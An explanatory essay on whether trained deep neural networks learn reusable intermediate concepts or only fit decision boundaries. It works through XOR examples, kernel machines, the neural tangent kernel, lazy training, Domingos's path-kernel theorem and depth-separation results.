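# Do Deep Neural Networks Learn Intermediate Concepts or Only Fit Decision Surfaces?

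## Two accounts of what a trained network has learned

A deep neural network is a mathematical function made of many layers of simple arithmetic. Its numerical settings, the weights, come from training on examples rather than from a programmer. Engineers can read every weight in a trained network, but they cannot easily explain how the weights together produce an answer. There are two competing accounts of what the network has learned. According to the first, it learns to compute intermediate quantities that match recurring parts of the world, such as wheels and windows, and combines these into an answer such as "car". According to the second, it fits one very complicated boundary between examples with different labels, as older statistical methods did on a smaller scale.

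### Classifiers and their boundaries

A classifier takes a list of numbers and returns one of a fixed set of labels. For example, a grey image of 20 by 20 pixels is a list of 400 brightness values, which can be treated as a point in a 400-dimensional space. The classifier divides this space into regions and assigns a label to each. Its decision surface is the boundary between regions with different labels.

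A linear classifier, the simplest kind, multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the results, and returns one label if the total exceeds a threshold and the other if it does not. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in *Deep learning*, a review in *Nature*, note that such a classifier can only divide the input space in two with a flat boundary. They illustrate this limitation with the Samoyed, a breed of white dog. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses may have little in common pixel by pixel, while photographs of a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose, against similar backgrounds, may have nearly identical pixel values. A linear classifier working on raw pixels cannot group the two dogs and leave out the wolf.

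One remedy is to weight features instead of pixels. A feature is a quantity that a model computes from the input and uses to reach its answer. If φᵢ(x) is the i-th feature of an input x, the score becomes f(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + ... + b, and training sets only the weights w and the constant b. A model that applies one learned weighting to fixed features is a shallow classifier. Logistic regression and support vector machines are examples.

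The support vector machine belongs to a family of shallow classifiers, the kernel machines, which score a new input by comparing it with the training examples:

f(x) = α₁K(x, x₁) + α₂K(x, x₂) + ... + αₙK(x, xₙ) + b

Here x₁ to xₙ are the training examples and K, the kernel, is a fixed measure of similarity. The popular Gaussian kernel equals 1 when two inputs are identical and falls towards zero as the distance between them grows. The coefficients α, which are learned in training, determine how strongly each stored example raises or lowers the score. Bengio and LeCun (2007), in *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI*, describe the result as a layer of "template matchers" with a linear classifier on top. One advantage of this design is that, for several common measures of error, finding the best coefficients is a convex problem, so the search cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally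 good. A kernel machine can also reproduce any labelling of its training set, so its boundary can bend as much as the data require.

A deep network differs in where its features come from. Between input and output it has hidden layers made up of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below and applies a simple non-linear function, most often one that replaces negative values with zero. The network is therefore a chain of functions, each applied to the result of the one before. artint.info's *Feedforward Neural Networks* defines depth as the number of functions in this chain. The last layer is usually just a linear classifier, but it works on features that the hidden layers compute, and training can adjust the weights in those layers too.

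Training uses gradient descent. A program runs some labelled examples through the network, measures the error of the scores, and calculates for each weight whether a tiny increase would raise or lower that error. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the whole process many thousands of times. The procedure has no separate target for detecting wheels or windows, so if a network that learned to label cars contains a wheel detector, the detector is a by-product of reducing errors on the label "car".

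### XOR: one answer, several constructions

The exclusive or (XOR) function is a simple illustration of the issue. It takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. No linear classifier can compute it. Kang's *Deep Feedforward Networks* shows that the linear model with the least squared error has both weights equal to zero and returns 0.5 for every input.

A network with one hidden layer of two units can solve XOR. One unit outputs 1 when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 0.5, so it computes OR ("at least one input is on"). The other outputs 1 when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.5, so it computes AND ("both are on"). The output layer subtracts AND from OR. A shallow classifier can also solve XOR if it is given the product x₁x₂ as a third feature, using the weights 1, 1 and −2.

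| x₁ | x₂ | OR | AND | OR − AND | x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two models agree on all four inputs, so an observer who sees only those inputs and the outputs cannot tell which model produced them. In this case, testing inputs between 0 and 1 would help tell the models apart. The network's decision surface is two parallel diagonal lines, and it outputs 1 between them. The shallow classifier, with its cut-off at 0.5, has a cross-shaped boundary formed by the lines x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.5. At (0.4, 0.4), the network outputs 1, but the shallow classifier outputs 0 because its score is 0.48, just under the cut-off.

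More testing does not always help, though. Take a Gaussian kernel machine that stores the four rows of the table as templates, with coefficient +1 for the two rows whose answer is 1, coefficient −1 for the other two, and b = 0. If g(t) is the Gaussian curve centred on zero, its score simplifies to

f(x) = −[g(x₁) − g(x₁ − 1)] × [g(x₂) − g(x₂ − 1)]

which changes sign exactly where x₁ = 0.5 or x₂ = 0.5. That is the same cross. One model multiplies its inputs together and the other compares them with four stored examples, yet away from the boundary itself they give the same label at every point of the plane. No record of inputs and labels, however long, could separate them.

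Every classifier has a decision surface, including one that relies entirely on detecting wheels and windows, so pointing out that a deep network has one doesn't settle the dispute. The dispute is over whether the network builds its surface from learned, reusable parts. Answering that requires examining how the network learns, what happens inside it, or the pattern of its mistakes.

### Four tests for an intermediate concept

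The literature uses the word "concept" loosely. Bengio and LeCun apply it to any quantity that depends strongly on the observed data and helps to build a representation that generalises well, and a great many useful statistics would qualify. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, asks for more. A part of a model represents a concept only if it becomes active when instances of the concept are present, and only if removing or altering that part takes away or changes the concept's role in the prediction. With two further conditions, on where the feature comes from and on how the network uses it, this gives four tests:

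1. Training produced the feature from data, and nobody put it in by hand.
2. The network reuses the feature for several answers, or composes it with others into further features.
3. Changing the feature inside the network changes the output.
4. The feature tracks a recurring property of the world.

The AND unit in the XOR network illustrates all of them. If gradient descent found the unit, training produced it. The network composes it with OR, and a slightly larger network that added two binary digits could reuse it, because AND gives the digit to carry and XOR gives the digit to write down. Forcing the unit to zero turns XOR into OR, which makes only the answer for (1, 1) wrong. The unit also tracks a simple property of the input, whether both numbers are on. The product x₁x₂ in the shallow classifier takes the same values as the AND unit and fails only on origin, because an engineer supplied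 it.

The last two tests are easy to confuse. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023) distinguishes a functional sense of "representation", in which an internal state has identifiable effects on behaviour, from a relational sense, in which the state corresponds to some aspect of the thing modelled. A unit may respond reliably to grass even though nothing later in the network uses it, and another may strongly affect the output without corresponding to anything in particular. Duede accepts that a network as a whole represents its target, as a highly idealised scientific model does, but finds no good general reason to believe that its units, layers and weights stand for individual aspects of that target.

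A separate, fifth question is whether people would recognise the feature. Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. Some fabric textures are typical of sweaters and would help a classifier tell sweaters from shoes, although people use other cues. A feature for such a texture could pass all four tests without having a name in any language. A search limited to nameable features would miss it, and it would be a mistake to conclude from such a search that the network had merely fitted a boundary.

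### The case for learned parts

Bengio and LeCun made the fullest early case that shallow methods would not be enough. Part of their argument concerns kernels that respond only to near neighbours, such as the Gaussian kernel. Similarity in pixels is a poor guide to similarity in shape. A capital U and a capital O in the same place share many more pixels than two capital Us a few pixels apart. As a W slides sideways across an image, a pixel in its lower half turns from white to black and back four times. A machine that matches templates therefore needs stored examples for all the positions, slants and styles a letter can have, and the number it needs can grow exponentially with the number of independent ways the letter can vary. LeCun and colleagues argued again in 2015 that features from a Gaussian kernel do not let a learner generalise well far from its training examples.

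Depth can also make a function much more compact to represent. XOR is the smallest case of parity, the function that returns 1 when an odd number of its N inputs are on. A tree of N − 1 XOR gates computes parity, with later gates combining the results of earlier ones. A two-layer formula that lists every combination with an odd count needs a term for half of all possible combinations. For 20 inputs, that is more than 500,000 terms, compared with 19 gates in the tree. Bengio and LeCun report that a Gaussian kernel machine also needs exponentially many terms for parity, and they argue that most functions with a compact deep form have no compact shallow one.

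Bengio and LeCun's own list of parity circuits, however, includes one with a single layer of only N threshold gates, each of which turns on once the count of ones reaches a certain number. For two inputs, those gates are OR and AND. The examples are therefore stronger evidence against fixed templates than against networks with one hidden layer, although Bengio and LeCun class both as shallow. Their argument is also about how large a shallow machine must be, since they grant that a large enough one can implement any specific function. A proof that a compact deep solution exists does not show that gradient descent will find it, and in 2007 networks with more than two or three layers were notoriously hard to train.

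In the talk *End-to-End Learning*, LeCun (2008) called kernel methods "glorified template matching methods" and said they were very useful but would not lead to machines that can perceive and act.

By 2015 deep networks trained well and were winning competitions in image and speech recognition, and the review by LeCun and colleagues described them as learning parts. The first layer typically detects edges, and the next detects motifs, which are arrangements of edges. A further layer may assemble motifs into parts of familiar objects, and later layers would detect objects as combinations of those parts. The review hedges this sketch with "typically", "may" and "would". In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) stated the idea more generally. They believe deep networks excel because features in one layer combine in many different ways to make more abstract features in the next.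 In support, they cite the finding that deep networks often generalise better than shallow ones with the same number of parameters. That finding fits their explanation, but a sceptic could answer that depth only produces better-shaped decision boundaries.

### Curve fitting and the crumpled paper ball

The best-known slogan on the other side comes from Judea Pearl, who won the 2011 Turing Award largely for work on reasoning with probabilities. In Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), Pearl said that all the impressive achievements of deep learning "amount to just curve fitting". He was objecting that machine learning stops at association, though people often take the remark as a denial that networks contain anything like concepts. A system can learn to connect fever with malaria without learning that malaria causes fever, so it cannot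 predict what would happen if someone intervened. The same objection would apply to a network with a perfect wheel detector. Pearl also told the interviewer that he was "very impressed", because nobody had expected curve fitting to solve so many problems.

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, comes closer to stating the rival account. *The limitations of deep learning*, a May 2017 post on the Keras Blog, describes every input as a point in a geometric space and every layer as a simple, continuous transformation of that space. Chollet compares the whole network to a person uncrumpling a ball of paper with a series of small movements, until the regions that belong to different answers are separated. Such a map from inputs to answers needs a dense sampling of training examples, and it soon stops making sense for inputs that differ from them. Chollet calls this local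 generalisation. The post also wrongly forecast that no deep-learning model, however much data it had, could turn a product manager's description of software into code, which language models now do routinely.

Its failure does not refute the geometric description, which is true of nearly every deep network whichever account is right. Smoothed versions of the OR and AND units are both continuous transformations of the plane and intermediate features. LeCun and colleagues themselves wrote in 2015 that hidden layers distort the input space until a flat boundary can separate the categories. The case against learned parts needs the further claim that the successive transformations contain no pieces with a stable meaning and a repeated use, and the paper ball gives no reason to believe that.

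Chollet now holds a weaker view. The chapter *Future of AI* in the current text of Deep Learning with Python still describes the models as big parametric curves, but it also acknowledges that they do "a decent job at acquiring abstractions at training time". In Chollet's view, they can't recombine those abstractions when a new kind of problem comes up. The evidence comes from ARC-AGI, a test Chollet designed using small grid puzzles, each with its own rule. Between 2019 and 2025 language models grew about 50,000-fold, while their scores on the original puzzles rose only from 0% to around 10%. But in December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a model that works through many reasoning steps before it answers, scored 76%, and 88% with far more computation. Chollet attributes these scores to the work done at test time. But o3 is itself a trained network run repeatedly, so whatever it recombines must rest largely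 on features learned in training. Chollet's remaining disagreement with Bengio, LeCun and Hinton is about how flexibly a network can use its learned parts and how many examples it needs to acquire them.

### Positions in between

Several philosophers accept parts of both accounts. Freiesleben splits the popular story into three claims, that networks perform well, that they learn human concepts, and that single units store those concepts. The evidence for good performance is strong. The evidence for human concepts is mixed, and Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn some human and some non-human ones. The most telling support comes from the reuse of features in transfer learning, in which engineers adapt a network trained on one task to a related task with little new data. If the network had learned only quirks of its first dataset, its features would be useless for the second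 task. The claim about single units has the weakest support, since units that supposedly stand for a concept often respond to it only weakly and do not play its role in the prediction. None of the four tests requires a single unit to store a concept, so a network could pass them with a pattern spread over many units even if the third claim is false.

In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) proposes that networks develop functional concept proxies rather than concepts. A full concept is stable and revisable, and its owner can keep enriching it by connecting it to other concepts. Ordinary training minimises one fixed measure of error, which gives little reason to expect networks to develop such concepts. A proxy, relative to a set of tasks, is something inside the system that plays the same causal roles as a concept on every task in the set but fails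 to do so on some task outside it. A network's proxy for "dog" might support correct labels on ordinary photographs but fail on another task where a person's concept would still work.

A referee asked Boge whether a linear regression with a term for socio-economic status would have such a proxy, and whether a support vector machine trained to pick out dogs would. Boge answers that the regression presumably would, but only because someone put the term in by hand. The support vector machine could conceivably have proxies too, even for unlabelled features such as ears and tails, but Boge knows of positive evidence only for deep networks. Boge adds that a proxy need not be an interpretable piece of the machine, and that good enough performance can justify attributing one. This makes the notion too permissive to decide between the two accounts, because models with the same performance can be constructed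 differently, as the XOR classifiers are.

Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, accepts evidence that networks learn relations among concepts that nobody labelled for them, but argues that it is difficult to say which concepts these are. The usual methods define a concept by a set of example images, or ask people to recognise it in the images that activate a unit most, and a set of images always fits more than one concept. The network may have picked up a shiny tube with horizontal bars where a person sees an aeroplane. If a method chooses the best match from a fixed list of concepts, the right one may also be missing from the list. In an earlier version of the argument, *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?*, Räz (2022) concluded that our ability to identify concepts in networks is "severely limited". Räz is a little more hopeful in the 2023 article,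 and recommends combining several methods and trying them on synthetic data. The objection weakens any claim that a feature tracks one particular property, but not the evidence that training produced the feature, that the network reuses it, or that changing it alters the output.

### What each account leads one to expect

The two accounts differ on sample complexity, the number of training examples a method needs to learn a task to a given accuracy. If deep networks learn reusable parts, then on tasks built from shared parts they should need far fewer examples than any method with fixed features, and a network that has learned one such task should learn a related one quickly. If they only fit boundaries, the number of examples should depend on how much the boundary twists, and a kernel machine with a well-chosen kernel should need about as many examples as a deep network. The comparison has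 to use networks whose features change substantially in training, which excludes those trained in what theorists call the lazy regime, where the weights move so little that the features stay nearly as they were at the start.

If a network learns intermediate concepts, it should contain units, or patterns across units, that respond to a recurring property and help identify several labels. Removing the pattern for wheels should impair recognition of cars and buses but not birds. If the network only fits a decision surface, activity in a middle layer would be one stage in a long transformation of the input, and no piece of it would mean much by itself. Removing a piece would then impair recognition of many labels in no particular order. The middle positions suggest a mixture, in which some patterns behave like concepts, few of them coincide with single units, and many have no human name.

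Mistakes are harder to interpret because both accounts can explain the same one. A boundary fitted to a limited sample should become less reliable as inputs move away from that sample. It may also run very close to ordinary inputs, which is one explanation of adversarial examples, inputs altered so slightly that a person would not change the label although the model does. A network that recognizes parts should make mistakes when a part appears on the wrong object. Chollet's book mentions a network that labels a leopard-print sofa as a leopard. Chollet attributes this to the absence of sofas from the training data, which left the fitted curve unconstrained for such inputs. But the network could equally have learned a feature for leopard spots that responded correctly, while the sofa's shape did not count heavily enough against the leopard label. The two explanations lead to different predictions.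 If a spot feature is responsible, the label should follow the print onto curtains, cars and coffee cups, and suppressing that feature should remove the label from all of them.

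## Theorems that describe a trained network as a kernel machine

Some theorems show that a deep network trained by gradient descent computes the same kind of formula as a kernel machine, a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples. This supports the decision-surface view if the measure of similarity is fixed before training starts. In that case, the network has learned no features of its own, and it should need as many examples as any other machine with that kernel. The most precise result, from 2018, covers very wide networks. A broader result from 2020 covers every model trained by gradient descent, but its measure of similarity changes during training, so it doesn't rule out learned features.

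### The neural tangent kernel

Write f(x; w) for a network's output on input x when its weights are w, and w₀ for the random weights it has at the start of training. As long as the weights stay close to w₀, a straight-line approximation describes the output well:

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀)

The gradient ∇f(x; w₀) lists, for each weight, how fast the output on x changes as that weight changes. The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The approximation can depend on x in a complicated way, but it is linear in the weights, so it is a shallow classifier whose features are the entries of the gradient.

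Every set of fixed features has a matching kernel, the inner product of the two inputs' feature lists. Here it is

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; w₀) · ∇f(x′; w₀)

*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) gave this kernel its name, usually shortened to NTK. Under this kernel, two inputs are similar if the same small weight changes would push the network's outputs on both in the same direction.

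The kernel governs how training changes the output. Suppose the error is half the sum of squared differences between the outputs f(xᵢ) and the targets yᵢ, and the steps of gradient descent are so small that the weights move continuously. They then move at the rate

dw/dt = −Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)

and by the chain rule the output on any input x, including one outside the training set, moves at the rate

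df(x)/dt = ∇f(x) · dw/dt = −Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

Each training example pushes the output on x in proportion to its own remaining error and its similarity to x. This is exact for any network, provided that K uses the current weights instead of w₀. But the weights change, so in general K changes too. If K stayed fixed, the equation would be linear, and training to zero error would end at

f(x) = f(x; w₀) + α₁K(x, x₁) + α₂K(x, x₂) + ... + αₙK(x, xₙ)

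where the coefficients α solve the n linear equations that make the formula fit all n training examples. This is a kernel machine with the untrained network in place of the constant b. Fitting one to squared error is known as kernel regression.

Jacot and colleagues proved that K does stay fixed in the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers. A network with a single hidden layer of m units shows why:

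f(x) = (1/√m) × [a₁σ(b₁·x) + a₂σ(b₂·x) + ... + aₘσ(bₘ·x)]

Here σ is the units' non-linear function, and the weights a and b start as random numbers of roughly size 1. The factor 1/√m stops the output from growing with m. It also makes the gradient for each weight about 1/√m. If every unit shifts its weights by about 1/√m in a helpful direction, the output changes by about m × (1/√m) × (1/√m) = 1, which is enough to fit a label. With a million units, each weight needs to move only about a thousandth. The kernel hardly changes either, because it is an average over units of quantities that depend on these weights. Averaging also removes the effect of the particular random weights the network started with, so as m grows, the kernel approaches a formula that depends only on the network's depth, σ and the spread of the initial weights.

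In one of their experiments, the kernel of a four-layer network grew noticeably over 200 training steps when the layers had 500 units, and barely changed when they had 10,000. Their proof concerns the limit of infinite width, but *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) proves a version for finite networks. For any chosen tolerance, a sufficiently wide network will, with high probability, match kernel regression's prediction on a test input to within that tolerance. The decision-surface account is correct for such networks, because the features that determine their predictions existed before training and so fail the first test for an intermediate concept.

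### Lazy training and the scale of the output

Width is only one way to produce this behaviour. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that essentially any model, of any size, trains like its linear approximation around the initial weights if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough number α. They called this lazy training. When α is large, a tiny change in the weights changes the output enough to fit the labels, so training ends before the output's gradients have changed much.

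A model with two weights, f(x) = α(ab − 1)x, is enough to see the effect. Both weights start at 1, so the output starts at zero. The only training example has x = 1 and target 3. The gradient has two entries, αbx for the weight a and αax for the weight b, so the tangent kernel is

K(x, x′) = α²(a² + b²)xx′

Since α² is constant, the kernel can change only through a² + b², which starts at 2. The weights a and b start equal and play the same role, so they stay equal.

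| α | ab needed to reach the target | a and b after training | a² + b² after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 100 | 1.03 | about 1.015 | 2.06 |

With α = 1 the kernel quadruples, and with α = 100 it grows by 3%. Both models end as f(x) = 3x, so the difference doesn't affect predictions here. It would matter in a model with more inputs, such as one with a separate pair of weights for each pixel of an image. With a small α, the kernel would grow most at the pixels that helped predict the label, so two images would count as similar mainly when they matched at those pixels. With a large α, the model would still treat the pixels as it did at the start.

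For squared error, Chizat and colleagues expect training to be lazy when a certain ratio is much less than 1. The numerator is the distance between the initial output and the target, multiplied by the size of the output's second derivative with respect to the weights. The denominator is the square of the size of the first derivative. In the example, the distance is 3, the second derivative has size α and the first has size α√2, so the ratio is 1.5/α, which is 1.5 for α = 1 and 0.015 for α = 100.

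The same reasoning explains the wide networks, where the scaling factor of 1/√m sets the size of the output. If the factor is 1/m instead, the output is so small that the weights must move substantially no matter how many units there are, and the features change even in the infinite-width limit.

Chizat and colleagues also tested whether lazy training harms learning. They used a "teacher" network with three hidden units to generate targets, then trained a larger "student" network on them. The student's units aligned with the directions of the teacher's units when its initial weights were small but not when they were large, though it fitted the training data in both cases. In a version with 100 input dimensions, the student's test error was higher when its initial weights were larger.

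The same paper compares lazy and ordinary training on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. After ordinary training, VGG-11 and ResNet scored 89.7% and 91.0% on test images. After lazy training, with α set to ten million, they scored 61.7% and 56.7%. Learned features explain only part of this gap. The lazy networks reached only 61.0% and 55.0% on their training images, because gradient descent makes very slow progress on this linear problem. Two other methods with fixed features scored above 82% on the same test set.

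### How far fixed kernels fall short on images

Solving the equations for the coefficients exactly avoids the slow training. Arora and colleagues worked out how to do this for convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. For each of several designs, they computed the kernel of an infinitely wide network and compared it with a finite network on CIFAR-10. Neither had the usual aids, such as altered copies of the training images. Half of the designs used global average pooling, which averages each final feature over all positions in the image before the last layer combines the features.

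| Layers | Network, no pooling | Kernel, no pooling | Network, pooling | Kernel, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.97% | 64.47% | 63.81% | 70.47% |
| 4 | 60.20% | 65.52% | 80.93% | 75.93% |
| 6 | 64.11% | 66.03% | 83.75% | 76.73% |
| 11 | 69.48% | 65.90% | 82.92% | 77.43% |
| 21 | 75.57% | 64.09% | 83.30% | 77.08% |

The best kernel reaches 77.43% accuracy, 5.5 points below the matching network. In the columns without pooling, which are more informative about depth, going from 3 layers to 21 adds more than 15 points to the network's accuracy but does not improve the kernel's. This fits the view that extra layers help mainly because training can fill them with useful features. However, the 3-layer network without pooling did not fit its training images, which makes the network's starting accuracy misleadingly low.

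Better kernels soon narrowed the gap. In *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2019) built local averaging into the kernel, added mirror images to the training set and reached 89% accuracy, matching AlexNet, a network from 2012. Their best kernel corresponds to an infinitely wide network in which only the last layer trains. In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) found that kernels beat finite networks in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer, but lost to finite convolutional networks. Large learning rates and a common penalty on large weights also broke the correspondence between finite networks and their kernels.

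*Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (Adlam, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest test. It used altered copies to expand the CIFAR-10 training set twentyfold, to a million images, and reached 91.2% accuracy with a fixed kernel. A finite network of the corresponding design, Myrtle10, scores 96.0%, so the kernel makes more than twice as many mistakes. But after training on synthetic images from a generative model, a Myrtle10 kernel scored 89.5% on new images of the same kind and a ResNet-18 network scored 89.4%. The kernels also beat the best previously reported results on three of six protein-prediction tests.

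A fixed kernel can perform much better when engineers choose it well. According to Adlam and colleagues, moving from a Gaussian kernel to the Myrtle kernel cuts the error rate on CIFAR-10 from around 40% to 10%. The improvement comes from convolution and pooling, which let the kernel compare small patches in different places instead of whole images pixel by pixel. Bengio and LeCun's example of the shifted letter U is therefore an argument against kernels that compare raw pixels, but not against all fixed kernels. However, computing the Myrtle kernel for all of CIFAR-10 takes about 300 hours on a graphics processor, compared with less than a minute for the Gaussian kernel.

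The gap also depends on the amount of data. *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* (2025) defines a "feature learning gap" as the kernel's test error minus the network's when both are trained on the same number of examples. It reports that the tangent kernel did about as well as a network on CIFAR-10 up to about 10,000 examples and then fell behind. On artificial tasks, including some where the answer depends on only a few directions in the input space, the kernel fell behind after about 1,000. *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (2026) proves that the tangent kernel is exponentially worse than the best possible method on some targets built by composing simpler functions. The exponential gap disappears when the target is smooth, and the paper warns against treating the result as a general comparison of kernels with networks.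 Results on CIFAR-10, which has only 50,000 training images, may therefore understate what learned features contribute when there is more data or more layered structure.

### Domingos's path kernel

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, argued that ordinary networks are kernel machines too, however far their weights move. The argument starts from the equation for df(x)/dt, lets the kernel change with the weights, and adds up all the changes over the course of training:

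f(x) = f(x; w₀) − Σᵢ ∫ Lᵢ′(t) Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt

Here Kₜ is the tangent kernel at time t, and Lᵢ′(t) is the derivative of the error on example i with respect to the network's output, which for squared error is just f(xᵢ) − yᵢ. Domingos then defines the path kernel, which adds up the tangent kernels that the network passes through on its way to its final weights:

P(x, xᵢ) = ∫ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt

Multiplying and dividing each term by P(x, xᵢ) gives the familiar form

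f(x) = a₁P(x, x₁) + a₂P(x, x₂) + ... + aₙP(x, xₙ) + b

in which b is the untrained network's output on x. Each coefficient aᵢ is the average of −Lᵢ′ over training, and the average gives more weight to the moments when Kₜ(x, xᵢ) was large. The formula is exact for infinitely small steps, approximate for the small steps that engineers use, and indifferent to the design of the network. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) adds that it survives a learning rate that changes during training, with only an extra weighting factor inside the integral.

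Domingos argues that this casts doubt on the common view that deep learning discovers new representations. In his account, a network's features are the gradients of a function that engineers chose in advance, and "all that gradient descent does is select features from this space". He also describes the weights as a superposition of the training examples, and says a network becomes unreliable far from those examples because kernel methods generally do.

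The conclusion does not follow, because the path kernel depends on the weights that training produces, whereas a support vector machine's kernel is fixed in advance. If the network develops a wheel detector during training, the detector helps determine which images count as similar. In the two-weight model with α = 1, the tangent kernel starts at 2xx′ and ends at 8xx′, and the path kernel adds up its values over the course of training.

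Domingos acknowledges in a remark that both the coefficients aᵢ and b depend on the test input x, whereas an ordinary kernel machine uses the same values for every test input. Suppose a network gets a training picture of a bus badly wrong early in training and right later on. The bus gets a large coefficient for a test image whose gradient resembles the bus's gradient only in the early phase, and a coefficient close to zero for a test image whose gradient resembles it only in the late phase. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022), a discussion of the theorem, defines the coefficients by the same weighted average.

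If the coefficients can vary with the test input, almost any function fits the form of the equation. A function f can be written as a₁(x)P(x, x₁) by setting a₁(x) = f(x)/P(x, x₁) wherever P(x, x₁) is not zero. The theorem specifies where the coefficients come from, but a model of this form need not behave like a support vector machine. Domingos also offers a version in which every coefficient equals −1. This version moves the error derivatives into the kernel, so the "similarity" of a test image to a training image depends partly on how wrong the network was about the training image.

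The theorem is also too general to distinguish between the two accounts, because it applies both to a lazy network whose random features never change and to a smoothed XOR network whose learned AND unit passes all four tests for an intermediate concept. Domingos also points out that two inputs can be far apart and still have similar gradients, as the peaks of a sine wave do, so the theorem does not reduce a network to matching pixels.

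*Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (October 2026) compares a trained network with kernel regression on the network's gradients. On one of the prediction tasks, the kernel's error was only about 6% higher than the network's when the gradients were computed after training, but about ten times the network's when they were computed before training. A kernel formula can therefore reproduce a trained network closely, but in this case it needed the features that training had produced.

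Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, calculate what a single training step does to a kernel. Their networks have many layers but no non-linear functions, and their scaling allows the features to change. Each layer has its own kernel, which measures how similar its responses to two inputs are. Before training, this is the same as the similarity between the raw inputs. After one step it becomes

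Kₓ + c Kₓ y yᵀ Kₓ

where Kₓ is the table of similarities between the raw inputs, y is the list of targets, yᵀ is the same list written as a row, and c is a positive number. The new term makes two inputs more similar if both resemble training examples whose targets lean the same way. It is 5 times as large in the second layer as in the first, and 14 times as large in the third. The change does not always help. It improves predictions when the inputs vary strongly along a direction related to the target, but if they vary equally in all directions it gives no advantage over the best-tuned regression on the original kernel.

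### Whether a lazy network has learned any features

St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) argue in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* that lazy networks do learn features. They build on a remark by Jacot and colleagues that as a layer gets wider, each hidden unit changes less, but the units' combined change remains significant. They trained a two-layer network on text and measured how far its last hidden layer moved. At a width of 10,000, the largest change in any single unit averaged 0.096, while the whole layer moved a distance of 4.9. At a width of 30,000, the figures were 0.138 and 10.6.

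St-Arnaud and colleagues also prove that the inner product between the layer's responses to two inputs changes during training, and they propose treating these changing responses as features. An earlier experiment by Yang and Hu seems to contradict them, because word representations from the lazy limit scored close to zero on a test of word analogies. St-Arnaud and colleagues reply that Yang and Hu used a linear network with one hidden layer, and that the result need not carry over to deeper, non-linear networks.

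The measurements are not strong evidence about the infinite limit, because the largest change in a single unit rose with width. In theory it should fall, so the networks may not have been close to the limit. The proof has a different weakness. With the scaling that Jacot and colleagues use, a layer of n units has a total length of about √n, so a combined change of fixed size is a shrinking fraction of the layer as n grows. An inner product can change while the relative similarities between inputs stay almost the same. Even if the movement in the hidden layers counts as feature learning, the limiting network still predicts exactly what kernel regression with a fixed kernel predicts, so features of this kind cannot reduce the number of examples it needs.

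Simon, Kunin and colleagues, including Jacot, take the usual view in their survey *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026). They say that researchers disagree about how to define feature learning, but that everyone requires at least that the hidden units' activity on a given input change during training. They say this does not happen in the infinite-width limit that the tangent kernel describes, which suggests that this limit is "not the right one to study". They still value linearised networks as models that theorists can solve, for example to work out which functions a given architecture learns most easily. But such models often overestimate how much data a network needs.

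*Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the same complaint more bluntly. If the kernel is frozen, nothing that happens inside the network during training affects how it learns, and "this cannot be the crux of deep learning".

Simon and colleagues prefer the other infinite limit, with its factor of 1/m, in which the hidden features adapt to the data and groups of units specialise in different patterns. But they note that the lazy description may fit the fine-tuning of language models, in which a model is trained further on a narrower task, because recent evidence suggests that this happens in a nearly linear regime. The kernel then comes from the gradients of a model already trained on a huge amount of text. Even if the model's features hardly change during fine-tuning, it learned them in that earlier training.

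## Theorems on when deep networks build intermediate features

Some functions need far fewer units in a deep network than in a shallow one, which is called depth separation. A sawtooth curve is a simple example. Two units can compute a tent-shaped function, which rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0 as the input goes on to 1. Feeding the tent's output into a second tent doubles the number of peaks, so ten tents in a row, with 20 units in total, produce 512 peaks. In a network with a single hidden layer, each unit can add only one bend, so the same sawtooth needs more than 1,000 units. Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, proved more generally that for every k there is a network with about 2k³ layers and a few units per layer that no k-layer network can approximate well without on the order of 2ᵏ units. Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The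 Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, found an exponential gap between two layers and three, counting the output layer. Their function depends almost entirely on the input's distance from the origin. A three-layer network can compute the squared distance first and then a function of it, but a two-layer network needs a width that grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

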